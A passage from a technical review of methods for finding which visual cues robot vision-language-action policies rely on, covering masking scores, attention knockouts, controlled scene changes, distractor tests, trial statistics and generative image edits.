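Here $m_{k,i}$ is 1 if mask $k$ leaves the location visible and 0 if the mask hides it, $\hat a_k$ is the action under that mask, and $p$ is the probability of leaving a location visible. The score is therefore the average change in action over the masks that hide the location.

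That average includes the effect of everything else the masks hide. Suppose each mask hides the cup, the bowl and a patch of wall independently, each with probability 0.7, and the squared change is 10 when a policy loses its cue and 0 otherwise. Two hypothetical policies would get these scores:

| Policy | Cup | Bowl | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the cup | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Uses either the cup or the bowl | 7 | 7 | 4.9 |

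The first policy ignores the wall, but the wall still scores 7 because 70% of the masks that hide it also hide the cup. The bowl scores 7 for both policies, although only the second policy uses the bowl. A region's score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other regions in the same map, so Zhang and colleagues use the scores for ranking.

They use 100 masks, which take 5.18 seconds on π0.5, compared with 0.079 seconds for an ordinary prediction. With 100 masks, chance still affects the ranking. For example, if 75 masks happen to hide a patch instead of the expected 70, its score rises by about 7%. They set $p$ to 0.3 but describe it inconsistently, as both the probability of keeping a cell and the masking ratio, so it's unclear whether a typical mask hides 70% or 30% of the image. They chose this setting because it disturbed the actions least, which doesn't show that it ranks regions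 most accurately.

### When squared error is a fair measure

A policy defines a probability distribution over actions, so the natural measure of a mask's effect is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole distribution before and after masking. Computing it directly is hard, but for two Gaussian distributions with the same fixed spread $\sigma$ in every direction it reduces to

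$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{\lVert \mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average actions. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 and the averages differ by 0.05, the divergence is 0.125. Since $\sigma$ is constant, squared error ranks regions exactly as KL divergence would.

The equivalence fails when a policy has several good options, such as passing an obstacle on either side. Blurring a patch of wall may leave the probability of each option unchanged, so the KL divergence is zero, but the squared error will be large if the action sampled before blurring goes left and the one sampled after goes right. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can be invalid in such cases. π0.5's actions also need not follow a Gaussian distribution. Zhu and colleagues use the same random starting numbers for the ordinary and masked images, which removes the noise from sampling.

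### The Nuisance Mass Ratio

Zhang and colleagues summarise each map with a single number. They label every part of the image as the robot, as task-relevant objects and supports such as the table, or as a nuisance region such as a wall, a reflection or a distractor. The Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR) is the share of the highest-scoring locations that fall in nuisance regions:

$$\text{NMR@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|H_k \cap \Omega_{\text{nuis}}|}{|H_k|}\right]$$

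$H_k$ is the highest-scoring $k$% of locations, and $\Omega_{\text{nuis}}$ is the nuisance region. Suppose an image has 200 patches, so $H_{10}$ contains 20. If 9 of these lie on the robot, 6 on the cup and counter, and 5 on the bowl, which is the nuisance region, the ratio is 5/20, or 0.25. Whether 0.25 is high depends on how much of the image the nuisance region fills. A map that picked patches at random would average 0.8 if the region filled 80% of the image and 0.1 if it filled 10%.

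To test whether the ratio predicts generalisation, they fine-tuned π0.5 on 18 simulated tasks and evaluated it on those and 23 new ones, with 25 trials per task in each of five runs. Success averaged 59% on the training tasks and 24% on the new ones. Across the 205 combinations of task and run, the correlation between NMR@10 and success was −0.77, so the ratio accounts for about 59% of the variation in success.

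This strong association is weaker evidence than it looks. Success on many tasks was identical in all five runs, so the effective sample is closer to 41 than to 205. Of the five cutoffs tried, 10% gave the strongest correlation. Pooling the familiar and new tasks may also inflate the correlation, because a difference between the two groups could produce it even if the ratio predicted nothing within either. Some failures probably have little to do with visual cues. The three training tasks with no successes involve fitting a ring onto a peg, hanging cups on a holder and sorting shapes, all of which demand precision.

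The experiment also compares tasks rather than policies. It doesn't test whether, of two policies for the same task, the one with the lower ratio will hold up better in a new room, which an engineer choosing between them would want to know.

In a second experiment, the researchers altered the nuisance regions in 1,000 episodes and checked whether the map changed when the action did. Changes in the map and the action had correlations of 0.64 to 0.78 for ISS and 0.49 to 0.64 for attention maps. ISS has an advantage in this test because it measures changes in action. The attention maps came from the image encoder alone, before the network combines the image with the instruction.

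A more basic limitation is that the ratio depends on the labels. A simulator supplies exact outlines, but on a real robot they have to come from a segmentation model, whose errors carry over into the ratio. Even with perfect labels, the ratio is zero for a policy that relies on the cup's colour when it should use the cup's shape. It is also zero for a policy that tracks its own arm in the image and replays a memorised path, because the robot always counts as relevant.

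### Blocking attention inside the network

Masking can also block connections inside a network. In an attention knockout, the experimenter stops some tokens from attending to others by setting the corresponding attention weights to zero. *VLA-Trace* reports this test for π0.5 and OpenVLA on four LIBERO suites, with 200 episodes per suite. The table gives average success in percent.

| What the action tokens can't attend to | π0.5 | OpenVLA |
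|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 96.9 | 70.5 |
| The image | 1.0 | 23.4 |
| All text | 83.1 | 0.0 |

π0.5 depends almost entirely on the image when it generates actions, while OpenVLA needs both sources. It would be a mistake to read the text row as a measure of how much each policy uses the instruction's meaning, though. Blocking only the instruction words cost π0.5 just 1.3 points. Blocking only the start marker and the newline, which say nothing about the task, cost 8.5. The instruction's indirect route to the actions, through the image features, also stays open.

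When the researchers prevented π0.5's image and text tokens from exchanging information before action generation, success on the Long suite fell from 93.5% to zero. When they also hid the text from the action tokens, success rose to 71.5%. Because removing more information restored most of the lost performance, missing information alone can't explain the first collapse. Text features formed without the image were probably disrupting the actions. With both restrictions in place, success on the Goal suite was 10.5%, about the same as when Fang and colleagues withheld the instruction altogether.

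### Do highly attended regions matter?

*VLA-Trace* also compares where the policies attend with how their success changes when an experimenter hides those regions throughout an attempt. Both policies direct about 60% of their attention to the robot and the task objects. The next table shows the average fall in success, in percentage points, for three policies.

| Hidden region | Replaced with | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
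|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target objects | Background colour | 76.5 | 47.8 | 60.3 |
| Target objects | Black | 45.9 | 16.3 | 47.3 |
| Gripper | Background colour | 52.9 | 52.3 | 3.1 |
| Gripper | Black | 6.7 | 8.7 | 1.6 |
| Whole robot | Background colour | 56.3 | 69.4 | 18.4 |
| Whole robot | Black | 14.5 | 66.0 | 8.8 |
| Background | Black | 25.3 | 30.0 | 27.1 |
| Background | Coarse mosaic | 7.8 | 2.8 | 4.9 |

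Taken together, the highly attended regions are necessary, but attention is a poor guide to how much each policy needs them. π0.5 and OpenVLA give the robot and objects similar shares of attention, yet when the robot is blacked out, one policy loses 14.5 points and the other loses 66.

The effect of a mask depends as much on what replaces the pixels as on which region is masked. Painting the gripper black leaves a clear silhouette, so π0.5 can still see where the gripper is and loses only 6.7 points. Filling the same pixels with the background colour removes the silhouette, and π0.5 loses 52.9 points. The policy apparently needs the gripper's position much more than its surface detail, which a single type of mask would not have shown.

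A policy's success under a mask is easier to interpret than a failure, which may only mean that the masked image was unfamiliar. X-VLA, another policy in the same study, succeeded in 94.2% of attempts on the Object suite when the target objects were filled in with the background colour, compared with 98.6% normally, so it hardly relies on the target being visible. Memorised object locations would explain this, although a faint outline of the objects may have remained.

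### Controlling for the mask itself

Any mask damages the image, so an experimenter needs to know how much of the effect comes from that damage and how much from hiding the content under the mask. *See like a Robot* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) has the best control in this literature. The researchers gave π0.5 a pointmap alongside each colour image. A pointmap stores the three-dimensional position, relative to the gripper, of the surface at every pixel. On eight simulated pick-and-place tasks, they hid parts of the pointmap and left the colour image unchanged.

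| Part of the pointmap hidden | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 52.9% |
| Robot and target object | 42.1% |
| Same shape, moved to an irrelevant place | 51.5% |
| Same number of scattered pixels | 52.5% |

The moved mask has the same size and shape as the original, so size and shape can't explain the 10.8-point drop. The policy had also learned during training to treat the filler as a missing depth reading. The drop may understate how much the policy uses these positions, because a mask that fits an object exactly still shows its outline.

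The experiment shows that those coordinates contribute to success, but it doesn't separate the robot from the target, and the policy could fall back on the colour image. In the *VLA-Trace* table, by contrast, the background mask is far larger than the gripper mask, so the two rows don't compare equal amounts of damage to the image.

### Removing the robot or the objects from one camera

In simulation, an experimenter can hide things without patches by leaving them out of the rendered image. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) hid the robot and objects from one camera at a time but kept them in the simulation, where they could still collide. It tested π0.5 and GR00T, each trained with and without pose readings, on 150 LIBERO episodes per condition. The table gives success rates in percent.

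| Missing from one view | π0.5, pose | π0.5, no pose | GR00T, pose | GR00T, no pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, scene camera | 50.7 | 13.3 | 46.7 | 23.3 |
| Objects, scene camera | 42.0 | 36.0 | 82.7 | 57.3 |
| Robot, wrist camera | 49.3 | 6.7 | 73.3 | 4.7 |
| Objects, wrist camera | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Success was between 93% and 99% when the same renderer left everything visible. These policies need the wrist camera's view of the objects, even though the scene camera still shows them.

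The pen experiment of Zhao, Lu and colleagues left open whether a policy without pose readings uses a fixed camera to see where its arm is. The rows about the robot help answer this. The policy evidently does, since hiding the robot from the scene camera cuts π0.5's success to 13.3%, compared with 50.7% when it has pose readings. A policy can therefore still learn to use the arm's pose when pose readings are removed from its inputs.

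The table also shows why a low masking score is ambiguous. GR00T with pose readings succeeds in 82.7% of attempts without seeing any objects through the scene camera. A test of that camera alone would suggest that its view of the objects hardly matters, but the policy could still see them through the wrist camera. Zhu and colleagues likewise argue in their analysis of masking that a region's relevance depends on what else the policy can see.

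### How much of the failure comes from the unfamiliar image

Zhu and colleagues also work out what an ideal mask would measure. Let $Y$ be the target of the prediction, $\hat Y$ the best possible prediction from the full image and $\hat Y^{-S}$ the best possible prediction without region $S$. For squared error, they prove that the value of the region is

$$V(S) = \mathbb{E}\lVert Y-\hat Y^{-S}\rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y-\hat Y\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert \hat Y-\hat Y^{-S}\rVert^2$$

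The second predictor is trained to use the information that remains without the region. A masking test instead keeps the same policy, which was trained with the region visible, and shows it an image unlike any in its training data. The measured change therefore reflects both the lost information and the policy's response to an unfamiliar image. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues describe their scores as estimates of relevance, not as causal effects in the physical world.

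Masking an image can sharply reduce a policy's success even when the information in that image is not essential to the task. Suh and colleagues found that turning the scene camera's image black reduced π0.5's success to 22%. After they retrained the policy with that image black in 20% of the training samples, success under the same fault rose to 94%.

Retraining changes what the policy relies on, so this doesn't show how much of the original failure was due to unfamiliarity. In the second experiment, the researchers left the policy's weights unchanged and, whenever the camera failed, replaced the features of the black image with the average features of normal training images. This supplied no current information about the scene, yet π0.5 went from 34 successes in 150 attempts to 97, so at least that much of the failure came from the network's response to blackness. The same replacement made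 almost no difference for a black wrist camera (35 successes before, 36 after), and it made a scene-camera blackout worse for GR00T, so no filler can be assumed neutral for every policy and camera.

The original policy is still the right one to test for shortcuts, because the question is what it uses, not what it could have learned to use. A collapse under a mask therefore needs repeating with other fillers before it counts as evidence that the policy relies on the masked region.

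Masking scores can improve training even when they are imperfect. Zhu and colleagues used the effects of masking image regions to train a small network to predict which regions matter. The network put 40.3% of its weight on regions that human annotators had marked as relevant, compared with 16.3% for π0.5's own attention. When they trained π0.5 to attend to the regions the network predicted, its success rate on four precise assembly tasks with a real robot rose from 77.0% to 91.5%. But they acknowledge that the scores come from the policy itself and so inherit its biases. If a policy uses the bowl to locate the cup, masking will mark the bowl as important, and this training could strengthen the shortcut.

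### From one action to a whole attempt

ISS measures how a mask changes the next prediction on recorded observations. On a running robot, small errors can accumulate and large ones can be harmless. A 1 cm deviation matters much more just before a plug meets its socket than in open space, but it adds the same amount to the score in both cases.

In an extreme example, Suh and colleagues made the wrist camera repeat its first image for the whole attempt. Over the first 20 steps, the policies with pose readings gave movement commands in almost the same direction as in normal runs, with a median cosine similarity of 0.99 or more (1 means identical directions). By steps 50 to 79, the similarity had fallen to −0.10 for π0.5 and 0.07 for GR00T. Each policy failed all 150 of its attempts. A test on the first few frames would have found almost nothing wrong, because a frozen image starts out correct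 and gradually becomes outdated.

Success rates can also hide differences in behavior. With a black wrist image, π0.5 succeeded in 21.3% of attempts and displaced other objects in 5.3%. With a frozen wrist image, it never succeeded and displaced other objects in 42.7%. On a real arm that had to put a block in a bowl, π0.5 never succeeded when the wrist camera image was black. It succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts when the scene camera image was black, but in two of those nine the arm touched something other than the block.

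### Swapping instead of hiding

Many of these difficulties arise because masking removes information. An alternative is to replace it with information from another ordinary scene. Suh and colleagues showed one camera the target in its original place and the other camera the same target 3 cm away, then measured how far the predicted movement shifted towards the new position. On their scale, 0 is no shift and 1 is the shift produced when both cameras show the new position. With the gripper less than 6 cm from the target, the shift for π0.5 with pose readings was 0.87 when only the wrist camera showed the new position and 0.03 when only the scene camera did. At 24 to 40 cm, the shifts were 0.61 and 0.38. The policy relies more on the scene camera when the gripper is far away than when it is close, and hiding a camera for the whole attempt would obscure this difference. They did not execute the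 predicted actions, so this test also has the one-step limitation.

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, makes the same kind of swap inside the network. In the kitchen example, the experimenter would run the policy on two images that differ only in the bowl's position, then copy one layer's activations from the second run into the first. If the gripper's aim shifts toward the bowl's position in the second image, those activations carry the position in a form that the policy acts on. Such a swap tests whether a pathway's content is enough to change the action, while a knockout tests whether the pathway is necessary. *VLA-Trace* draws this distinction but leaves such swaps to future work.

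Suh and colleagues swapped weights instead of activations to find which part of π0.5 had adapted to a blacked-out scene camera, moving one component at a time from the retrained policy into the original. Swapping in the vision-language backbone raised success under blackout from 22.7% to 90.0%, while the image encoder raised it to 38.0% and the part that generates actions to 26.0%.

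## Controlled changes to the scene and distractor tests

An experimenter can change the scene itself, for example by laying down a tablecloth or adding a second cup, and let the robot attempt the whole task. Unlike masked images, the robot's images stay realistic, and the test is closed-loop.

The basic design compares the policy's success in its training scene with its success after one change to that scene. If the tablecloth and the lighting change together, nobody can tell which caused a drop in success.

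### One change at a time on a real robot

Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOSNAP*, ran this kind of test on a real Franka arm. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 30 demonstrations for each of ten tasks, such as putting bread on a plate or closing a laptop. Before each trial they reset the objects to prescribed positions. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the task within a fixed number of steps and the result was stable. They then made six changes, one at a time:

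- **Object position:** they moved the object about 10 cm in a fixed direction.
- **Distractors:** they put cubes and fruit on the table (a condition they label "background").
- **Lighting:** they turned off the room light.
- **Table texture:** they covered the table with a tablecloth.
- **Camera:** they moved the camera to another fixed viewpoint.
- **Starting pose:** they started the gripper from a different fixed pose.

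The instruction and the target object stayed the same. The tests also included a policy trained on a mix of real demonstrations and simulated ones from scenes that RoboSnap reconstructs from a single photograph. Each success rate (%) in the table is an average over 300 trials, 30 per task.

| Change | Real demonstrations | Real and simulated demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 41.7 |
| Distractors | 29.0 | 39.0 |
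| Lighting | 26.3 | 37.3 |
| Table texture | 25.7 | 35.0 |
| Object position | 16.7 | 33.0 |
| Camera | 13.3 | 31.7 |
| Starting pose | 5.7 | 23.3 |

The starting pose, the camera and the object's position clearly affect the policy trained only on real demonstrations. The drop with distractors, from 98 successes to 87, could easily be chance, and the drops for lighting and texture are borderline.

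Zhang and colleagues report that simulated data reduced the average loss in success from 13 to 8 percentage points. As a share of each policy's normal success, the loss fell from 41% to 20%, a larger improvement. However, the simulated data included the same six kinds of change, so the result doesn't show that the policy would tolerate other kinds.

Each change also had only one version, and another tablecloth or viewpoint might have given a different result. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (Vo, Hanyu and colleagues, 2025) compared several background changes on a real arm. A new backdrop behind the table did little harm to three of four ordinary VLAs but sharply reduced π0.5's success. Coloured papers on the table typically lowered these policies' success by 10 to 15 points, and a patterned tablecloth lowered it by another 5 to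 15. A test that changes only the backdrop could therefore miss a policy's dependence on the surface around the object.

### Finding out which cue the robot follows

A robustness test like this one shows that a factor matters, but finding out which cue the policy follows requires a cue-conflict test. Suppose the instruction is "pick up the red cup", and in every demonstration the red cup is on the left, a blue cup is on the right, and the person picks up the red one.

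To test robustness, the experimenter could replace the red cup with a grey one in the same place and compare 20 trials with each cup. If the success rate falls, colour matters, but perhaps only because the policy has trouble locating a grey cup. If the success rate stays the same, the policy may be reaching to the left, or for whichever cup isn't blue.

In a cue-conflict test, the experimenter swaps the two cups so that a policy following colour would reach right and one following position would reach left. If the gripper goes left in 15 of 20 trials, the policy is probably following position, because choosing sides at random would produce a split at least this uneven only about 4% of the time. If the gripper closes between the cups, the policy may be averaging the two cues.

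This test needs a control, because a robot that never learned to reach right would also go left. The experimenter can put a red cup alone on the right and check that the robot can pick it up. Another cue-conflict test swaps the camera viewpoints that two tasks had in training.

*ManipScope* applies this logic to many policies by replaying the same starting scene with several instructions, each naming a different object. A policy that always chooses the same object can't follow them all. A robot that chose objects at random would follow both instructions a quarter of the time in a scene with two objects, and every instruction 16% of the time across the benchmark's scenes. Ten trained policies followed every instruction in only 3.9% of 1,000 starting states. In 68% of states, they moved the same object first regardless of the instruction.

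Several controls rule out other explanations for the failure. An agent built on the language model GPT-6 followed every instruction in 44 of 50 states, so the requests were feasible. Nine of the ten policies could do at least nine of the ten related training tasks, so they had most of the necessary skills. The failure also appeared in unmodified training scenes, where five of six policies never moved the blue block first when told to pick it up. This is probably because each block task in the training data has one fixed goal, which makes the instruction redundant.

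Success rates in single scenes hid the fact that policies were ignoring the request. The policies succeeded 77.0% of the time when asked for the smaller block, which they tended to pick anyway, but only 1.2% of the time when asked for the block on a plate. One exception was LingBot-VA, which followed the named colour in all ten starting states of a three-colour scene.

Where the arm goes after the target is removed can also be informative. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a policy told to pick up salad dressing grasped a can of soup that stood in the dressing's place, and reached for the empty spot when nothing replaced the dressing. No visible object could have attracted the gripper there, so a memorised location is the most plausible explanation.

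A conflict can also begin partway through a task. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) describes early versions of its policy that kept moving towards an object after the instruction changed. The newer policy moved briefly towards the old target, then turned and grasped the new one. It also put a cup into a shoebox when told to, although a shoe was nearby and shoeboxes don't usually hold cups.

### Choosing distractors

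The effect of a distractor depends on the object and on the training data. Vo and colleagues fine-tuned four VLAs on 2,000 real demonstrations, each with a single grocery item on an otherwise empty table. With one item on the table, every policy succeeded at least 80% of the time. As they added one, four and then seven other items from the training set, success fell below 10%.

In simulation, *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found much less harm from distractors. Adding unseen objects to LIBERO scenes lowered success only marginally for five of the ten policies, including π0. Moving the target object lowered success much more. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) added one, three or five objects, and seven policies kept 78% of their normal success on average. This was the mildest of the 22 changes it tested.

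Training history may explain much of the difference. In the grocery experiment, every distractor had been a target in training, so the policies had learned to reach for it. The demonstrations also never showed two items together, so the policies never had to choose between them. LIBERO's training scenes contain other objects, and the objects Fei and colleagues added had never been targets. But the experiments also used different robots and tasks. And when Vo and colleagues used only unseen items, π0 still succeeded in just 11% of attempts. A direct test would be to train one policy to pick up the mustard and another without any mustard, then put mustard beside the ketchup for both.

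A distractor's similarity to the target determines which cues a policy can use to tell them apart. *ResCue* (2026) tests a two-armed robot with bowls that have the same shape but different colours, and with yellow corn beside a yellow banana. Colour identifies the right bowl but helps little in distinguishing the corn from the banana. Across these two tasks and a third, Diffusion Policy averaged 28.3%, π0 31.7%, and a policy given an extra visual cue marking the target 60.0%. If the distractors had differed from the target in both colour and shape, a policy could have passed using either.

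A robot can pick the wrong object even when it looks different from the target. *Distracted Robot* (2025) shows a robot grasping a screwdriver instead of a similarly shaped spoon, but also one taking a blue, box-shaped can of meat instead of a green, cylindrical soft-drink can.

*Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (2026) compares distractors that resemble the target, arbitrary objects, and objects of the same kind with different properties. With a few distractors of the same kind, success did not fall steadily as their number grew, so testing only one number of distractors could be misleading.

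The distractor's placement also matters. *Veo-Act* (2026) keeps the target in the same position and runs 30 trials with a distractor and 30 without. In one version, the distractor is in the wrist camera's view but the target is not. In another, the distractor is in the arm's path to the target, so a robot may fail by hitting it without ever mistaking it for the target. Placing the same distractor outside the arm's path would distinguish failures caused by collision from those caused by confusion.

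In the absent-target test of Vo and colleagues, the table holds one item and the instruction names another, so the correct response is to do nothing. For most mismatched pairs, versions of π0 and π0.5 still picked up the item, often in more than 75% of attempts. But every demonstration had ended in a grasp, so the policies had never been trained to do nothing. The test therefore doesn't show that they couldn't distinguish between items such as ketchup and mustard.

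### Results by factor

*Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced 19 simulated tasks with 11 factors of variation and was among the first papers to measure the effect of each factor separately. The factors ranked in a consistent order of difficulty in simulation and on a real robot. *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on 20 tasks with 14 kinds of change, and success fell by 30–50%.

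More recent benchmarks modify LIBERO because several policies now score above 97% on the original, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). When Zhou and colleagues moved objects from their training positions, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped from above 90% to zero. π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of attempts on the Goal suite.

LIBERO-Plus contains 10,030 modified tasks. The table gives success rates (%) for five of its factors. The last row is MCF-Proto, a policy from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) that represents its actions in a local coordinate frame chosen based on the observation.

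| Policy | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Background | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 85.0 | 81.4 | 68.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 74.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 10.4 | 38.7 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 69.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, all suites | 55.6 | 21.7 | 92.7 | 91.0 | 68.7 |
| Same, trained on varied scenes | 92.8 | 30.3 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 77.6 |
| MCF-Proto | 69.7 | 66.0 | 98.3 | 93.3 | 82.1 |

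As in the RoboSnap tests, changes to the camera and the starting pose hurt performance the most. Training on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations almost solved the camera problem but raised success from new starting poses by only 8.6 points. MCF-Proto did much better on starting poses. This fits the earlier finding that a policy's action coordinates affect whether it works in a new layout.

The ranking of factors depends on the size of the changes. Fei and colleagues moved the camera to as much as twice its normal distance, or by 15 to 75 degrees around the scene. Chen and colleagues turned the camera by at most 15 degrees and moved it by at most 5 cm. A 30-degree turn and a new wallpaper can't be measured on a common scale, so a finding that cameras matter more than backgrounds applies only to the particular changes that a benchmark tested.

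Chen and colleagues test each change at three strengths. π0.5 kept 67.0% of its normal success rate under slight motion blur, 35.6% under medium blur and 0.5% under strong blur, while another policy, TBD-VLA, kept about 68% at all three strengths. Testing at only one strength could have shown almost no difference between the two policies or a very large one.

Their language results show why a robustness failure doesn't reveal which cue a policy relies on. Adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 0.5% of its normal level. Yet when Fang and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction, it still succeeded in most tasks outside the Goal suite. Evidently, a change to the text can make the policy fail even on tasks where it doesn't need the text's meaning to succeed.

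Good robustness scores are just as hard to interpret, because a small drop in success can come from matching scenes to stored examples. In *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) built a system that finds similar moments in the demonstrations and copies their actions, with no policy training. It scored 91.7% on LIBERO, and its success fell less on LIBERO-Plus than did the success of any policy they compared it with.

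### Pairing trials and scoring behaviour

Some starting layouts are easier than others, so a fair comparison uses the same layouts in both conditions. In simulation, the experimenter can reuse the random seed. On a real table, marks or an overlaid photograph can help return objects to their places. Alternating between the conditions prevents gradual changes in daylight from affecting only one condition.

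Pairing also makes the analysis more sensitive, because only pairs with different outcomes provide information about the difference. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares policies trained with and without a new method on 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks. When the camera moved, one policy trained with the method succeeded on 71 tasks where its baseline failed, and the reverse happened on 9. For another policy and its baseline, the counts were 31 and 28, which is no evidence of a difference.

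Success rates alone don't show how a distractor causes failures. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) scores correct intention, wrong-object attempts and success separately. When the researchers added a distractor to a carrot-and-plate task, the success rate of a fine-tuned π0 fell from 36% to 22%, although the policy always showed the correct intention and never tried to take the wrong object. The distractor evidently disrupted the policy's execution of the task rather than its choice of object.

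A wrong-object score should account for the gripper brushing against one object on its way to another. *ManipScope* records both the first object touched and the first object moved by at least 5 cm. In 21 trials, the robot touched a wrong object first but still succeeded. In 15 of these, that object had moved less than 5 cm, so counting touches would have overstated the number of wrong choices.

Partial-progress scores give credit for steps such as reaching, grasping and lifting. They distinguish a robot that nearly succeeds from one that never moves, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) develops a statistical test for comparing policies by these scores. For studying shortcuts, the score has to record which object the robot handled, because otherwise a robot that lifts the wrong cup gets most of the points.

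### Changing two factors together

Changing a single factor, like masking a single region, can miss a cue if the policy can use another cue instead. A robot that can find its cup by colour or by position may fail only when both change.

Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each single change and each pair. Write $s_{00}$ for success with no change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ for success with one change, and $s_{11}$ for success with both. Their measure of interaction is a covariance, which simplifies to

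$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}s_{00} - s_{10}s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11})^2}$$

One way to predict a policy's success under two simultaneous changes is to multiply their separate effects. If a policy succeeds 100% of the time normally, 80% in new lighting and 60% from a new viewpoint, multiplication predicts 48% with both changes. Fei and colleagues consistently found that combined changes did more harm than multiplication predicts, so adequate scores on single changes may overestimate how well a policy copes when several things change at once.

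The sign of the interaction depends on the choice of prediction, though. Adding the two drops in the example predicts a 40% success rate. If the robot succeeded in 44% of trials, the interaction would be harmful by the multiplication rule and helpful by the addition rule. A negative value also doesn't show that the policy has a backup cue, because two changes together may make the image harder to read.

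### How many trials are enough

Real-robot studies often use 10 or 20 trials per condition, which is enough to detect only large effects. Suppose a robot succeeds in 16 of 20 trials on a bare table and 11 of 20 on a tablecloth. Fisher's exact test takes the 27 successes as given and calculates how often chance would divide them this unevenly. If the tablecloth has no effect, the probability that $k$ of the 27 fall in the bare-table group is

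$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{20}{27-k}}{\binom{40}{27}}$$

Summing over $k = 16$ to 20 gives 0.088, and including equally uneven results in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.18. This 25-point difference is therefore weak evidence that the tablecloth matters, and no evidence that it is harmless. The same percentages with 40 trials per condition (32 successes against 22) would give a p-value of about 0.03. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size would require around 60 trials per condition.

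Pairing the trials would not make the difference in the 20-trial example statistically significant. Even in the best case, five pairs favour the bare table and none favours the tablecloth, which gives a p-value of 0.06.

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends reporting the number of trials along with the success rate. It illustrates a Bayesian analysis with one policy that succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and another that succeeded in 11 of 17. If every success rate was equally plausible before the trials, there is about an 89% probability that the first policy is better. Such a probability is often more useful to an engineer than a result of "not significant".

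Testing more factors makes false positives more likely. If none of six changes has any effect and each test has a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one apparently significant result is about 26%. Adding trials until a result becomes significant also inflates the error rate, unless the test is designed for repeated checking. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) develops a sequential test designed for this, which lets an experimenter stop early when the difference is large.

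Simulated copies of real scenes make it practical to run more trials. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) builds these copies from a video and can add chosen distractors. Across seven tasks and five kinds of policy, success rates in simulation and reality had an average correlation of 0.911. A particular tablecloth or distractor may still have different effects in the two, so the changes that matter most also need some trials on the real robot.

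## Editing scenes with generative models to test and retrain policies

Changing a real scene is slow because someone has to fetch the tablecloth, put every object back in place and run the robot again. An image-editing model can make a similar change to a photograph in seconds. In the kitchen example, an engineer could take the first camera image of each demonstration, have the model move the bowl 10 cm to the left, and check whether the policy still aims at the cup. The edited image shows a counterfactual scene, a version of the original in which only one chosen factor differs.

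Early systems such as GenAug and ROSIE, both from 2023, used generative models to make training scenes more varied. ROSIE adds or replaces objects with a diffusion model. Xing and colleagues later varied their training images in a similar way by swapping viewpoints and fruit. Researchers now also edit images to find out which changes affect a trained policy, and to remove clutter from a robot's view while it works.

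### From a photograph to a test

A typical test has six steps:

1. A segmentation model outlines whatever must stay the same, usually the robot, the target and the place where the target has to go.
2. An editing model changes one factor in the rest of the image, such as the colour of the table.
3. The engineer makes the same change in the other cameras' images, and in later frames if the test covers more than one moment.
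4. A person or a vision-language model compares each edit with the original and rejects the failures.
5. The policy receives the original and the edited images, with the same instruction and pose readings.
6. The engineer compares the two predicted actions, or lets the policy act on generated images and compares the outcomes.

Keeping edits consistent across a robot's cameras is difficult. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) edited the overhead and wrist images separately with the same written prompt, and the added objects differed in shape between the two views. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) edited only the overhead image and had a video model generate the other three views from it. In *SceneForge*, Li, Wicks and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by editing a 3D model of the scene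 and rendering every view from it, so shadows and reflections change along with the object. But a robot's photographs don't directly provide such a model.

### When the recorded action is still correct

Retraining on an edited image requires an action label, and the easiest one to get is the action the demonstrator already supplied. That label stays valid only if the demonstrator would have done the same thing in the edited scene. It is still valid if the edit changes the wallpaper, but not if it moves the cup, because the recorded action reaches for the cup's old position. Training on that image and action would teach the policy to ignore where the cup is. Adding a jug in the arm's path also makes the label invalid, since the recorded action would knock the jug over.

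Moving the bowl is a valid edit as long as the bowl stays out of the arm's way, and it breaks the correlation behind the shortcut. Once the bowl is no longer always 20 cm to the left of the cup, a policy that uses the bowl's position at all has a higher training error than one that uses only the cup's.

Pakdamansavoji, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues (2025) turn this principle into rules in *Improving Robotic Manipulation Robustness via NICE Scene Surgery*. Their editor never deletes or covers the target, leaves very large objects alone, and puts a new object only where an old one stood. They avoid adding extra objects or rearranging existing ones, because checking whether the recorded movement would still be safe requires understanding the arm's path in three dimensions.

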